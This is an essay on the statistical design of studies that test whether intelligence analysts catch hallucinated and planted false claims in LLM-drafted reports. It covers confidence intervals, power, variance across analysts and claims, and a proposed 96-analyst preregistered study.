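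In the SmartBook study, analysts examined the system's sources closely at first but checked less as they got used to it. Gangi Reddy and colleagues describe this as growing trust, but it could also be the beginning of automation bias. The study cannot show which, because it did not record whether the claims that analysts stopped checking were sound. Eight of the ten analysts agreed that the information was accurate and reliable, but an automatic check found that the cited passages fully supported only 69.2% of the sentences. The check uses a language model that makes mistakes, and a badly cited sentence may still be true, but the gap is a good reason not to treat analysts' opinions of accuracy as a measure of error detection.

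Mukhopadhyay observed that when the students assessed the online security of three real businesses, they left sensitive details out of their prompts to protect the clients' privacy. An experiment with invented sources would probably have missed this. The vague prompts may partly explain why ChatGPT's answers were often too general to help with verification. All three businesses gave the assessments top marks, but their owners could not know which weaknesses the students had overlooked.

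Researchers can use sessions like these to try out a test of error detection before running it. Asking a few analysts to think aloud would soon show whether they understand the instructions, for instance whether they think "flag any wrong claim" includes a planted post that the draft reports accurately. The sessions can also help researchers choose a time limit. Nitzl and colleagues used a pilot study to set a limit of 25 minutes for the main part of their task, but they report that both groups still solved fewer items towards the end, which they attribute to the limit. In a test of reviewers, an analyst who ran out of time before reaching a false claim would count as having missed it.

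### How many users it takes to find a fault

Suppose a share p of users would run into a particular fault during a session. The chance that one user does not is 1 − p, and the chance that none of n users does is (1 − p)^n. The chance of seeing the fault at least once is therefore:

1 − (1 − p)^n

A test with five users has an 84% chance (1 − 0.69^5) of revealing a fault that affects 31% of users, but only a 23% chance of revealing one that affects 5%. For the rarer fault, ten users raise the chance to 40%, and about 36 are needed to reach 84%. Four people used each chatbot in the study by Srikanth and colleagues, which gives a 77% chance of revealing the more common fault and a 19% chance of revealing the rarer one.

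The formula assumes the researchers notice every fault that occurs. Two members of Srikanth's team reviewed the recordings and logged 140 incidents, but kept only the 52 that both had noted. If researchers record a fault in only half of the sessions where it occurs, p drops from 31% to about 15%, and the chance that five users reveal it falls from 84% to 57%. The formula also assumes every user has the same chance of meeting the fault. If a tool garbles names written in Arabic, analysts who work only on English sources will not discover it, however many are tested.

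Seeing a fault once is enough to start fixing it, but not to estimate how common it is. If one of five test users runs into it, the 95% confidence interval for the share of all users who would is 0.5% to 72%.

### What ten people leave open

That interval is an exact one, meaning that researchers calculate it directly from the probabilities of each possible count and do not rely on the bell curve, which is unreliable for small samples. Suppose all ten analysts in a study catch an error. If only 69.2% of all analysts would catch it, the chance of this result would be 0.692^10, or about 2.5%. The usual 95% method allows 2.5% at each end, so 69% is the lowest rate that is still compatible with the result. The same method gives:

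| Analysts who catch the error | 95% interval for the true rate |
|---|---|
| 5 of 10 | 19% to 81% |
| 8 of 10 | 44% to 97% |
| 10 of 10 | 69% to 100% |
| 15 of 30 | 31% to 69% |
| 30 of 30 | 88% to 100% |

An agency could conclude little from the first row. If the true detection rate were 19%, human review would miss most such errors, while at 81% it would be a fairly strong safeguard.

Comparisons between groups are even less certain. If 5 of 10 analysts catch an error with a new tool and 5 of 10 catch it without the tool, the true difference could still be as much as roughly 40 percentage points in either direction. The study would therefore not show that the tool had no effect.

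Palmieri and colleagues call human evaluation in this field systematically underpowered, and cite Srikanth's study as an example. Statistical power is the chance that a study detects an effect of a stated size if it exists. The criticism is fair if someone uses the study to estimate a rate or compare groups, but it does not apply to the list of faults, which did not come from testing for an effect.

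### Twenty-nine soldiers and deepCOM

Nitzl and colleagues gave soldiers 50 news articles and 30 minutes to answer a commander's questions about a 2017 poison gas attack in Syria. Fourteen of them could question an LLM-based search, read automatic summaries and see names and places highlighted. The other 15 had the same interface with an ordinary keyword search. Seven military intelligence experts, who had no time limit, supplied the standard for scoring.

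On the open-ended questions, the group with AI averaged 18.2 points and the control group 11.5. The 95% interval for the difference, calculated from the published averages and standard deviations, is about 2 to 12 points. This is good evidence that deepCOM helped these soldiers find answers under time pressure, but it doesn't show how well they caught deepCOM's mistakes. Three participants avoided the highlighting because of mistakes such as labelling people as places, but nobody counted the mistakes that participants missed.

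The paper's timings are weak evidence for its suggestion that AI saves time. The experts, who worked without AI and without a deadline, took 3 hours and 49 minutes on average. The group with AI took 30 minutes, which was the limit for both groups of soldiers.

A small sample can also create an apparent contrast between types of question. Nitzl and colleagues conclude that the AI functions helped mainly with direct factual questions, because the groups did not differ significantly on three blocks of more complex ones. But the group with AI outscored the control group by a weakly significant 0.74 points on the fourth block, which they count among those with a benefit, and by 0.71 points on the fifth, which they count among those without a clear benefit. Scores varied more on the fifth block, and the 95% interval there runs from about half a point in favour of the control group to 1.9 points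 in favour of the group with AI, so the tool may have helped at least as much with those questions.

Small subgroups cause similar problems. The paper found no significant relationship between performance and gender, but only seven participants were women, so it could have missed a considerable difference.

The ten participants in the study by Srikanth and colleagues rated their familiarity with threat intelligence, automation tools and LLMs from 1 to 5, with medians of 4, 3 and 2. Each participant rated automation tools exactly one point below threat intelligence, and LLMs exactly two points below it. The participants who knew most about threats therefore also knew most about LLMs, so no comparison among them could show which kind of knowledge mattered. Even a much larger sample with the same pattern would have had this problem. Such regular answers also make it doubtful that the ratings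 measured three separate things. Ten self-ratings from 2024 are also weak evidence, particularly two years later, that LLM familiarity is low among experienced professionals, although Palmieri and colleagues cite the median of 2 to support that claim.

### Why small studies tend to exaggerate

Researchers often use the effect found in a small study to decide how many people a larger study needs. An estimate as uncertain as the one from the deepCOM experiment is not much help for this. The difference between the groups was about 1.1 standard deviations, with a 95% interval from roughly 0.3 to 1.9. The number of participants needed is inversely proportional to the square of the effect, so a study designed to detect an effect of 0.3 would need about 40 times as many people as one designed to detect an effect of 1.9.

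If the researchers look only at significant results, the estimate will probably also be too high. Suppose 50% of analysts catch a certain error without an aid and 70% catch it with one, and a study tests ten analysts in each group. With samples this small, the usual exact test gives a significant result only if the groups differ by at least five people, for example 5 of 10 against 10 of 10. That is a difference of 50 percentage points, when the true difference is 20, so every study that finds a significant benefit will overstate it by a factor of at least 2.5. Only about one study in 18 will find a significant difference, but if journals and news reports favour those studies, readers will think the aid is far better than it is.

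The true benefit of deepCOM may likewise be smaller than 6.7 points. With groups of 14 and 15 participants and scores that varied this much, a difference had to be nearly 5 points to be significant. This is a reason to expect a smaller difference if someone repeats the experiment, but it doesn't prove that the published figure is too high, because a single study can also underestimate an effect. Researchers can reduce the problem by publishing every result with its interval, whether or not it is significant, and by planning the next study around the smallest effect that would matter to an agency.

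### A few experts and many judgements

Despite these objections, a study of a few people can be informative if each person makes many judgements. Suppose five analysts each check 400 claims, half with the cited passage shown next to the claim and half without it. In each half, 100 claims are false. One analyst catches 60 of the 100 false claims without the passages and 80 with them. Her gain is 20 percentage points, with a 95% interval from about 8 to 32. If the other four show similar gains, the researchers have in effect run the same experiment five times with the same result. They can be fairly confident that the passages helped these five people, which a study with one judgement from each of ten people could not establish.

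This reasoning only works if the effect appears in each person, not just in pooled totals like those Ranade and colleagues published for their ten threat hunters. Researchers must also randomly assign which claims each analyst sees with the passages, and her way of working must not change much during the experiment. If she gets tired or learns the researchers' favourite tricks, the later judgements measure something different from the earlier ones. The claims also need to vary, since 100 wrong dates would show only how she handles dates.

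The approach is most convincing for mechanisms that probably work similarly in most people, such as overlooking a changed digit in a long number. It is less convincing for learned habits, such as deciding when to open a source. Five analysts from one office may all check the same way because the same person trained them.

Having each analyst check hundreds of claims also suits short tasks better than the review of whole reports. Checking 400 claims would take an analyst about four or five hours at the speeds in the study by Irons and colleagues, but about 18 hours at the speed of Mei and colleagues' participants. If only 4% of the claims were false instead of half, she would have to check 5,000 to see the same number of errors (200).

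In one SmartBook study, an expert analyst edited 94 of the system's summaries until they met professional standards, inserting far more text (49.6%) than the analyst deleted (2.3%). Gangi Reddy and colleagues take the small amount deleted as a sign that the drafts are a sound starting point. But the analyst would also have deleted little if they had missed false claims. If the researchers had planted errors in the summaries and asked several analysts to edit them, they could have measured the share of those errors each analyst caught.

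Even precise hit rates for a few analysts do not give a rate for the profession. Suppose the five analysts in the example catch 40%, 55%, 60%, 75% and 90% of the false claims without the passages, an average of 64%. Treating their 500 judgements as coming from 500 different people gives a 95% interval of 60–68%. Accounting for the differences between the five analysts widens the interval to 40–88%. Testing each of them on another thousand claims would hardly narrow it, because the uncertainty comes from not knowing how other analysts would perform.

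The wider interval also relies on the analysts having been chosen at random. But Gangi Reddy and colleagues recruited analysts through existing contacts, and Nitzl and colleagues used volunteers from a single master's course. People who volunteer to test an AI tool may be unusually interested in AI or suspicious of it, and no calculation based on their answers alone can correct for that.

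## How many analysts and test items a study needs

Palmieri and colleagues want studies of human oversight to include at least 30 participants. Whether 30 is enough depends on how many errors each participant has a chance to catch, and on whether the study measures one group or compares two.

### Thirty analysts with one error each

Suppose 30 analysts each review a report containing one false claim, and 15 of them catch it. The 95% confidence interval for the true hit rate is about 33% to 67% by the Wilson method, so the agency still would not know whether its reviewers miss a third of such errors or two thirds.

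A comparison needs far more people. Suppose researchers want to know whether showing the cited passages raises the hit rate from p₁ to p₂, and each analyst again judges one false claim. The usual formula for the number of analysts in each group is:

n = [1.96 × √(2p(1 − p)) + 0.84 × √(p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂))]² ÷ (p₂ − p₁)²

Here p is the average of p₁ and p₂. The 1.96 comes from testing at the usual 5% level. The 0.84 comes from requiring 80% power, which Brysbaert and Stevens (2018), in *Power Analysis and Effect Size in Mixed Effects Models*, describe as a compromise between certainty and cost. To tell 50% from 70%, researchers need:

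n = [1.96 × 0.693 + 0.84 × 0.678]² ÷ 0.2² ≈ 93

That makes 186 analysts in total. With two groups of 15, the same formula gives 80% power only when the true difference is more than 40 points, for example 50% against 94%. The exact test, which is stricter with small groups, would need about 50% against 97%.

Studies of working professionals rarely get that many people. Kamali and colleagues recruited 32 analysts, and the comparable experiments they list had 29 journalists, 48 factory workers and 20 designers. Getting more judgements from each analyst is usually easier than finding more analysts.

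### The claims are a sample too

If 30 analysts each judge the same 20 false claims, the study has 600 judgements. These provide less information than 600 judgements by different people on different claims, because some analysts are better reviewers than others and some claims are harder to catch. The agency wants a result that holds for its other analysts and for future errors, so both the analysts and the claims are samples from larger populations.

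The variance of the average hit rate therefore has three parts:

variance = A/n + I/m + E/(nm)

A study has n analysts and m false claims. A is the variance between analysts, I is the variance between claims (the items), and E is the remaining variance, from causes such as a lapse of attention or one analyst's special knowledge of ports. Adding analysts reduces A's contribution to the variance of the average, adding claims reduces I's, and adding either reduces E's.

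Nobody has measured these quantities for intelligence analysts, so the values here are guesses: A = 0.025, I = 0.04 and E = 0.185. They mean that analysts' hit rates have a standard deviation of about 16 points and that the catch rates of different claims have one of 20 points. Together they add up to 0.25, the variance of a yes-or-no result when half of the errors are caught. For 30 analysts and 20 claims:

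0.025/30 + 0.04/20 + 0.185/600 ≈ 0.0031

The square root of this, 0.056, is the standard error, and the 95% margin is 1.96 times as large, or 11 points. Other combinations give:

| Analysts | False claims, the same for everyone | 95% margin |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 20 | ±14 points |
| 30 | 20 | ±11 points |
| 300 | 20 | ±9 points |
| 30 | 60 | ±8 points |

Tripling the number of claims helps more than recruiting ten times as many analysts. If the 20 claims happen to be easy, testing 300 analysts will give a precise detection rate for those claims but still overestimate the rate for errors in general. Even with unlimited analysts, the margin of error would stay at almost ±9 points, because I/m does not depend on n, the number of analysts.

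Judd, Westfall and Kenny (2017) explain in *Experiments with More Than One Random Factor* that psychologists often overlook this, averaging each participant's answers and then analysing the averages as if only the participants were a sample. In the study with 300 analysts, this method would give a margin of about ±2 points when the real one is ±9. Judd and colleagues warn that such analyses produce many significant results that may not hold up with other items. They also cite a review of one research field in which the average study had 80 participants but only 12 items.

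Kamali and colleagues' main analysis allowed for differences between analysts but not between images. Their intervals therefore describe how the results might change if other analysts judged the same images, and are less informative about how they might change with other images.

Radiology has the same problem, because hospitals need results that hold for other radiologists and other patients. The software described in *Multireader sample size program for diagnostic studies* helps researchers plan sample sizes that account for both. Radiology studies often use few readers and many cases. *Impact of AI on Breast Cancer Detection Rates in Mammography by Radiologists*, for example, used 17 readers and 500 cases. It quotes advice to use at least four readers, and preferably more.

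Four analysts would be too few if the guesses above are about right. Even with 500 false claims, the margin would be roughly ±25 points, partly because four people give a poor estimate of how much analysts differ. Adding test items cannot fix this. In the simulations in *Determining Roe and Metz model parameters for simulating multireader multicase confidence-of-disease rating*, doubling the number of cases halved the error variance but left the variance between readers unchanged.

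### Getting more from the same analysts

Sixty false claims are a lot for one analyst to check, but not every analyst has to see all of them. Judd and colleagues suggest dividing participants into groups that each respond to a different set of items. With three groups of 10 analysts and 20 false claims per group, each analyst still judges only 20, but the study covers 60. The variance becomes:

0.025/30 + 0.04/60 + 0.185/(30 × 20) ≈ 0.0018

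The margin is ±8 points, almost the same as if all 30 analysts had judged all 60 claims. The extra work falls on the researchers, who have to write and label three times as many false claims.

Researchers comparing two conditions should use the same claims in both, so that a hard claim lowers both hit rates and has little effect on the difference between them. The difference will still vary from claim to claim because the aid helps more with some errors than others. For example, a cited passage may expose a wrong date at once but not help analysts spot an unsupported inference.

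Letting every analyst work under both conditions removes most of the variation between analysts in the same way. Assume that the benefit of an aid has a standard deviation of 10 points between analysts and another 10 between claims. Thirty analysts could then detect these differences with 80% power:

| Design | Smallest detectable difference |
|---|---|
| Two groups of 15, one false claim each | More than 40 points |
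| Two groups of 15, the same 60 false claims in both | About 18 points |
| All 30 analysts in both conditions, 30 of the 60 claims in each | About 8.5 points |

Thirty participants can be enough for a comparison if they make many judgements and work under both conditions. However, what they learn in one condition may affect how they work in the other. Participants who saw both versions could also easily guess the purpose of some comparisons, such as telling people that either a colleague or an LLM wrote the draft.

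### Planning by simulation

The formulas above are approximations, and they don't cover missing answers, unequal groups or more complicated analyses. Researchers can account for these by simulating the study on a computer. *Estimating power in (generalized) linear mixed models* (Kumle, Võ and Draschkow, 2021) describes how researchers generate an artificial data set in which the effect exists, run the planned analysis on it, and repeat both steps many times. Power is the share of runs that give a significant result.

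The estimate is only as reliable as the assumptions used to generate the artificial data. Kumle and colleagues recommend basing those assumptions on data from an earlier, independent experiment where possible, and repeating the simulation for several plausible effect sizes.

Published effect sizes are often too large, and they can also mislead researchers because they depend on how many items each participant's score is averaged over. Brysbaert and Stevens reanalysed an experiment in which 1,020 people responded to 420 words, and related cues sped up responses by about 16 milliseconds. When they averaged each person's times over 20 words, the effect was 0.19 standard deviations. When they averaged over all 420 words, it was 0.87, because averaging over more words removes more noise. Someone who planned a 20-item study around the 0.87 figure would recruit far too few people.

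In their simulations with this data set, 40 people and 40 words gave only 41% power. They recommend at least 1,600 observations per condition for reaction-time experiments, for example 40 people and 40 items. Studies of people who review intelligence reports should not adopt this figure, because those reviewers give yes-or-no verdicts and may differ from each other in other ways. Setting a target for total observations is also not enough, since 400 analysts who each judged the same four claims would also produce 1,600.

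Researchers have to run the simulation before they collect the data. *Effects of flanker size and flanker eccentricity on the spatial integration*, a reading experiment, reports a power of 100% from simulations on samples of its own results. Kumle and colleagues advise against such calculations because power calculated from a finished study's own result adds no information beyond its p-value.

Simulation can also expose a faulty analysis. Kamali and colleagues, for example, could have simulated data in which training raised accuracy by 10 points and the two sets of images were equally hard. Their main analysis subtracts one group's gain from the other's, so it would have estimated the effect of training at about zero on average. A few runs would have revealed the problem before any analyst took part.

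### Showing that review is good enough

An agency deciding whether to rely on its reviewers should set a minimum hit rate and a maximum false-alarm rate before the study. It should count the review as good enough only if the whole 95% interval for the hit rate is above the minimum and the whole 95% interval for the false-alarm rate is below the maximum.

Suppose analysts must catch at least 70% of false claims. A study with 30 analysts and 60 false claims has a margin of error of about ±8 points. If the analysts catch 80%, the interval runs from 72% to 88%, so they pass. If they catch 75%, it runs from 67% to 83%, and the result is inconclusive. The study would show that they fall short only if the whole interval were below 70%.

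Good reviewers can fail such a test by bad luck. To have an 80% chance of passing, their true hit rate must exceed the minimum by 2.8 standard errors (1.96 for the 95% confidence interval plus 0.84 for 80% power). If the standard error is 4 percentage points, the margin is about 11 points, so reviewers need a true hit rate of about 81% to have that chance of passing a test with a 70% minimum.

With 30 analysts and one false claim each, at least 27 would have to catch the error for the whole exact confidence interval to be above 70%. If the true detection rate were 80%, this would happen in only about 12% of studies.

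Reviewers must also pass a test for false alarms, because they could reach any minimum hit rate by objecting to everything. If they have an 80% chance of passing each test and the results are independent, their chance of passing both is only 64%.

Setting the limits requires a judgement about harm. A maximum false-alarm rate of 10% allows about 2.4 mistaken objections in a report with 24 sound claims. The agency should set a separate minimum detection rate for each kind of error, since an average would hide differences between them.

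A non-significant difference is no substitute for this kind of test. The textbook chapter *How big a sample do I need?* notes that a small study can miss a real effect. Suppose an agency compares faster review software with its current version, using 93 analysts per group and giving each analyst one false claim to catch. Even if about half of each group catches the error, the confidence interval for the difference runs from 14 percentage points worse with the faster software to 14 points better.

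The agency should instead decide the largest loss it could accept, say 5 points, and require the whole interval to show a smaller loss. If the software makes no difference, a study with one false claim per analyst would need about 1,570 people in each group to have an 80% chance of meeting that requirement. If everyone used both versions on 60 false claims, about 150 analysts would be enough under the earlier assumptions.

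### A complete design

A study can test all three kinds of error with 96 working analysts, 12 from each of eight organisations. Each analyst attends two sessions of two hours. The study randomly assigns 48 analysts to be told that an LLM wrote the drafts and 48 to be told that a human colleague did, but both groups read identical texts. The first group's results measure how well analysts review AI drafts, and comparing them with the second group's results shows whether the supposed author makes a difference.

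A third group that received only the sources would show how many errors the drafts add. It would take another 48 analysts, so it is worth including only if the agency is still deciding whether to use drafts.

Every analyst reviews four long reports and six short ones:

| Material | Seen by each analyst | In the whole study |
|---|---|---|
| Long reports of 25 claims | 4 | 12 subjects, 2 versions of each |
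| Hallucinated claims | 10 | 60 |
| Claims from planted sources | 6 | 36 |
| Sound claims | 84 | About 300 |
| Short reports for framing | 6 | 18 subjects, 3 versions of each |

The long reports test whether analysts catch hallucinated and planted claims. The 12 report topics are divided into three sets of four. Each report has two versions with different false claims, so a claim that is false in the version some analysts read is correct in the version others read. Each analyst sees four reports, one with no false claims and three with five or six each. Analysts work with a closed archive of sources. If the archive contains nothing that disproves a planted claim, marking it "unconfirmed" counts as catching it.

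Sixteen of the 100 claims are false. That is probably a higher rate than analysts see at work, but if only 4% were false, each analyst would have to review 400 claims to see 16 errors.

Each analyst reads two short reports slanted in each direction and two balanced ones. None of the reports contains false claims. After each report, the analyst estimates the probability of an event, such as the opening of a naval base at Velm.

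Analysts read the short reports first, with 12 minutes for each, because looking for false claims in the long reports might make them suspicious of everything they read afterwards. They then get 30 minutes for each long report, or 72 seconds per claim. Participants took about 46 seconds per claim with full articles in the study by Irons and colleagues, and about three minutes in the one by Mei and colleagues. A pilot study has to test whether the limit resembles a normal working deadline. Analysts reopen the short reports only at the end, to say whether each was slanted, in which direction and how. All of this, including instructions, takes about three hours and 40 minutes, which leaves some time for breaks.

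The primary outcomes are the hit rates for hallucinated and planted claims, the false-alarm rate, and the influence of framing. Time spent, quality of corrections, confidence and recognition of slant are secondary. The researchers set thresholds for the first three primary outcomes in advance, for example that analysts catch at least 70% of hallucinated claims and at least 50% of planted ones, with a false-alarm rate of at most 10%.

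Reviewers have to meet all the limits, so the tests of those limits need no correction for multiple testing. The comparison between the supposed authors does need one, because it tests for an effect on three outcomes: hallucinated claims, planted claims and framing. If the supposed author made no difference to any of them and the tests were independent, at least one would still be significant in 14% of studies (1 − 0.95³). Holm's method corrects for this by requiring the smallest of the three p-values to be below 1.7%, the next below 2.5% and the largest below 5%.

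### The analysis and the public plan

The researchers analyse the verdicts on claims with a mixed model, which estimates the average effects together with the variation between analysts and between claims. One suitable version is:

Z(chance of a flag) = b₀ + b₁ × false + b₂ × colleague + b₃ × false × colleague + analyst and claim terms

"False" is 1 for a false claim and 0 for a sound one, and "colleague" is 1 if the analyst believes a colleague wrote the draft. For a typical analyst and claim in the LLM group, b₀ is Z(F) and b₁ is the sensitivity, d′. When analysts believe a colleague wrote the draft, b₂ is the change in how readily they flag sound claims and b₃ is the change in d′. The analyst terms let analysts differ in how readily they flag claims and how well they tell false ones from sound ones. The researchers fit one model for hallucinated claims and another for planted ones, and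 also publish the raw counts.

Before the first session, the researchers preregister the study by placing a dated plan in a public register. The plan states the limits, the primary outcomes, the number of analysts, the rules for excluding answers and the exact model. They deposit the test reports and answer key at the same time but keep them private until the study ends, so that participants can't look them up. Palmieri and colleagues call for preregistration because it stops researchers from choosing their measures after seeing the results.

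A public plan also lets readers compare what the researchers expected with what happened. The Lahore team's plan in the AEA RCT Registry was to have 25 doctors in each group, which the team said would let the trial detect a difference of 8 points. The trial had 22 in each group, and the confidence interval in *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* was about 5.7 points either side of the estimate. At 80% power, an interval that wide corresponds to a detectable difference of about 8 points, so the team had estimated the variation between doctors well.

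Preregistered plans can change for good reasons. Kamali and colleagues had planned to use 50 images before the training and 50 after, but technical difficulties on a secure server reduced both numbers to 40. They reported the change and said they made it before collecting any data. They had also preregistered the regression that subtracts one group's gain from the other's, but preregistering an analysis does not make it correct, so the plan should also include a simulation.

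### How precise the study would be

In the LLM group, 48 analysts each judge 10 of the 60 hallucinated claims. The variance of the hit rate is:

0.025/48 + 0.04/60 + 0.185/(48 × 10) ≈ 0.0016

This gives a margin of ±8 points. Similar calculations for the other outcomes give:

| Outcome | 95% margin |
|---|---|
| Hit rate for hallucinated claims | ±8 points |
| Hit rate for planted claims | ±9 points |
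| False-alarm rate, if it is about 10% | ±3 points |
| Influence of framing on estimates | ±8 points |
| Effect of the supposed author on the hit rate for hallucinated claims | ±9 points |

The study could show that an agency's reviewers meet the 70% minimum if their true hit rate is about 80% or higher. It is less suited to studying automation bias. With 80% power, it could detect an effect of the supposed author only if that effect were at least about 12 points, or 14 at the strictest level of Holm's method. An effect of 10 points would reach ordinary significance only about 60% of the time.

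The study would probably detect a 14-point framing influence like the one in the Velm example. It could not show that the influence is acceptably small unless the agency set a generous limit. With a limit of 10 points, reviewers would be unlikely to pass even if the slant had no effect on them, because the margin of error alone is most of the 10 points. Agencies that want to prove the influence is small need more analysts and more subjects.

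Results for each type of hallucinated claim would also be imprecise. If the 60 claims were divided equally among six types, the margin of error for each would be about ±16 percentage points, which is too wide to rank the types.

All of these margins depend on guesses about quantities that no study of analysts has measured. The figure for framing assumes that an analyst's estimates vary by a standard deviation of 20 points for reasons unrelated to the slant, and that the effect of the slant varies by 10 points between analysts and between subjects. The figure for false alarms assumes that the variance splits among analysts, claims and the remainder in the same proportions as for hits.

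The margins of error for the hit rates are not very sensitive to these guesses. If analysts and claims both varied twice as much as assumed, with the total variance unchanged, the margin for hallucinated claims would grow from ±8 to ±10 points. Claims from the same report may also be hard for the same reason, such as a badly written source. If a quarter of the variance between claims were variance between reports, the margin would be about ±9 points. A pilot with a few analysts and many claims would give better values for the simulation, though it would estimate A poorly with so few analysts.

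### Finding 96 analysts

Four hours from each of 96 analysts is 384 hours, or nearly ten working weeks for one person. That is a modest amount of time for eight organisations to provide together, but a lot to ask of one. Researchers can make participation easier by building every report from invented or openly available sources, so that reading the reports requires no security clearance. The software still has to run on each organisation's own network.

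A partner inside the profession probably makes it easier to recruit analysts. Kamali and colleagues recruited theirs through the Laboratory for Analytic Sciences at North Carolina State University, and one of the four researchers works at the US National Security Agency. An agency may also fear that its analysts will score badly, so the researchers should agree with it in writing, before anyone knows the results, to publish them without naming the agency.

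Eight organisations with 12 analysts each are better than three with 32. Judd and colleagues note that when one sample is nested within another, as analysts are within organisations, enlarging the higher-level sample usually increases power more than enlarging the lower-level one. If average hit rates varied between organisations with a standard deviation of 5 points, the margin of error would grow only slightly with eight organisations but would widen to about ±10 points with three. Three organisations are also too few to estimate that variation.

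Twelve analysts per organisation is also convenient because two supposed authors, three sets of long reports and two versions of each set make 12 combinations. Each organisation can then have one analyst in every combination, so differences between organisations can't be confused with differences between reports. If each organisation had its own reports, nobody could tell whether a low hit rate came from weak reviewers or from errors that were hard to spot.

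Researchers who repeat a study should write new reports for it. *Replicating Studies in Which Samples of Participants Respond to Samples of Stimuli* argues that repeating an experiment requires a new sample of items, often a larger one, as well as new participants. If ten teams all used reports on the same 12 topics, they would learn a lot about those topics, but pooling their data would not remove the effects of anything unusual about them.

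Researchers who cannot get enough analysts may use proxies, such as journalists, fact-checkers, retired analysts or students of intelligence. Proxies are useful for testing the instructions and finding false claims that nobody or everybody catches. Their results cannot show how well analysts perform unless both groups have reviewed the same reports and the difference in their performance is known with reasonable precision. Researchers should therefore report proxies' results separately and never count proxies toward the target number of analysts.

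A single agency with only 30 analysts should tell all of them that an LLM wrote the drafts and leave out the comparison with drafts attributed to a colleague. If each analyst still judged 10 of the 60 hallucinated claims, the margin of error for the hit rate would be about ±9 points. The result would apply to that agency's analysts and might not hold elsewhere.
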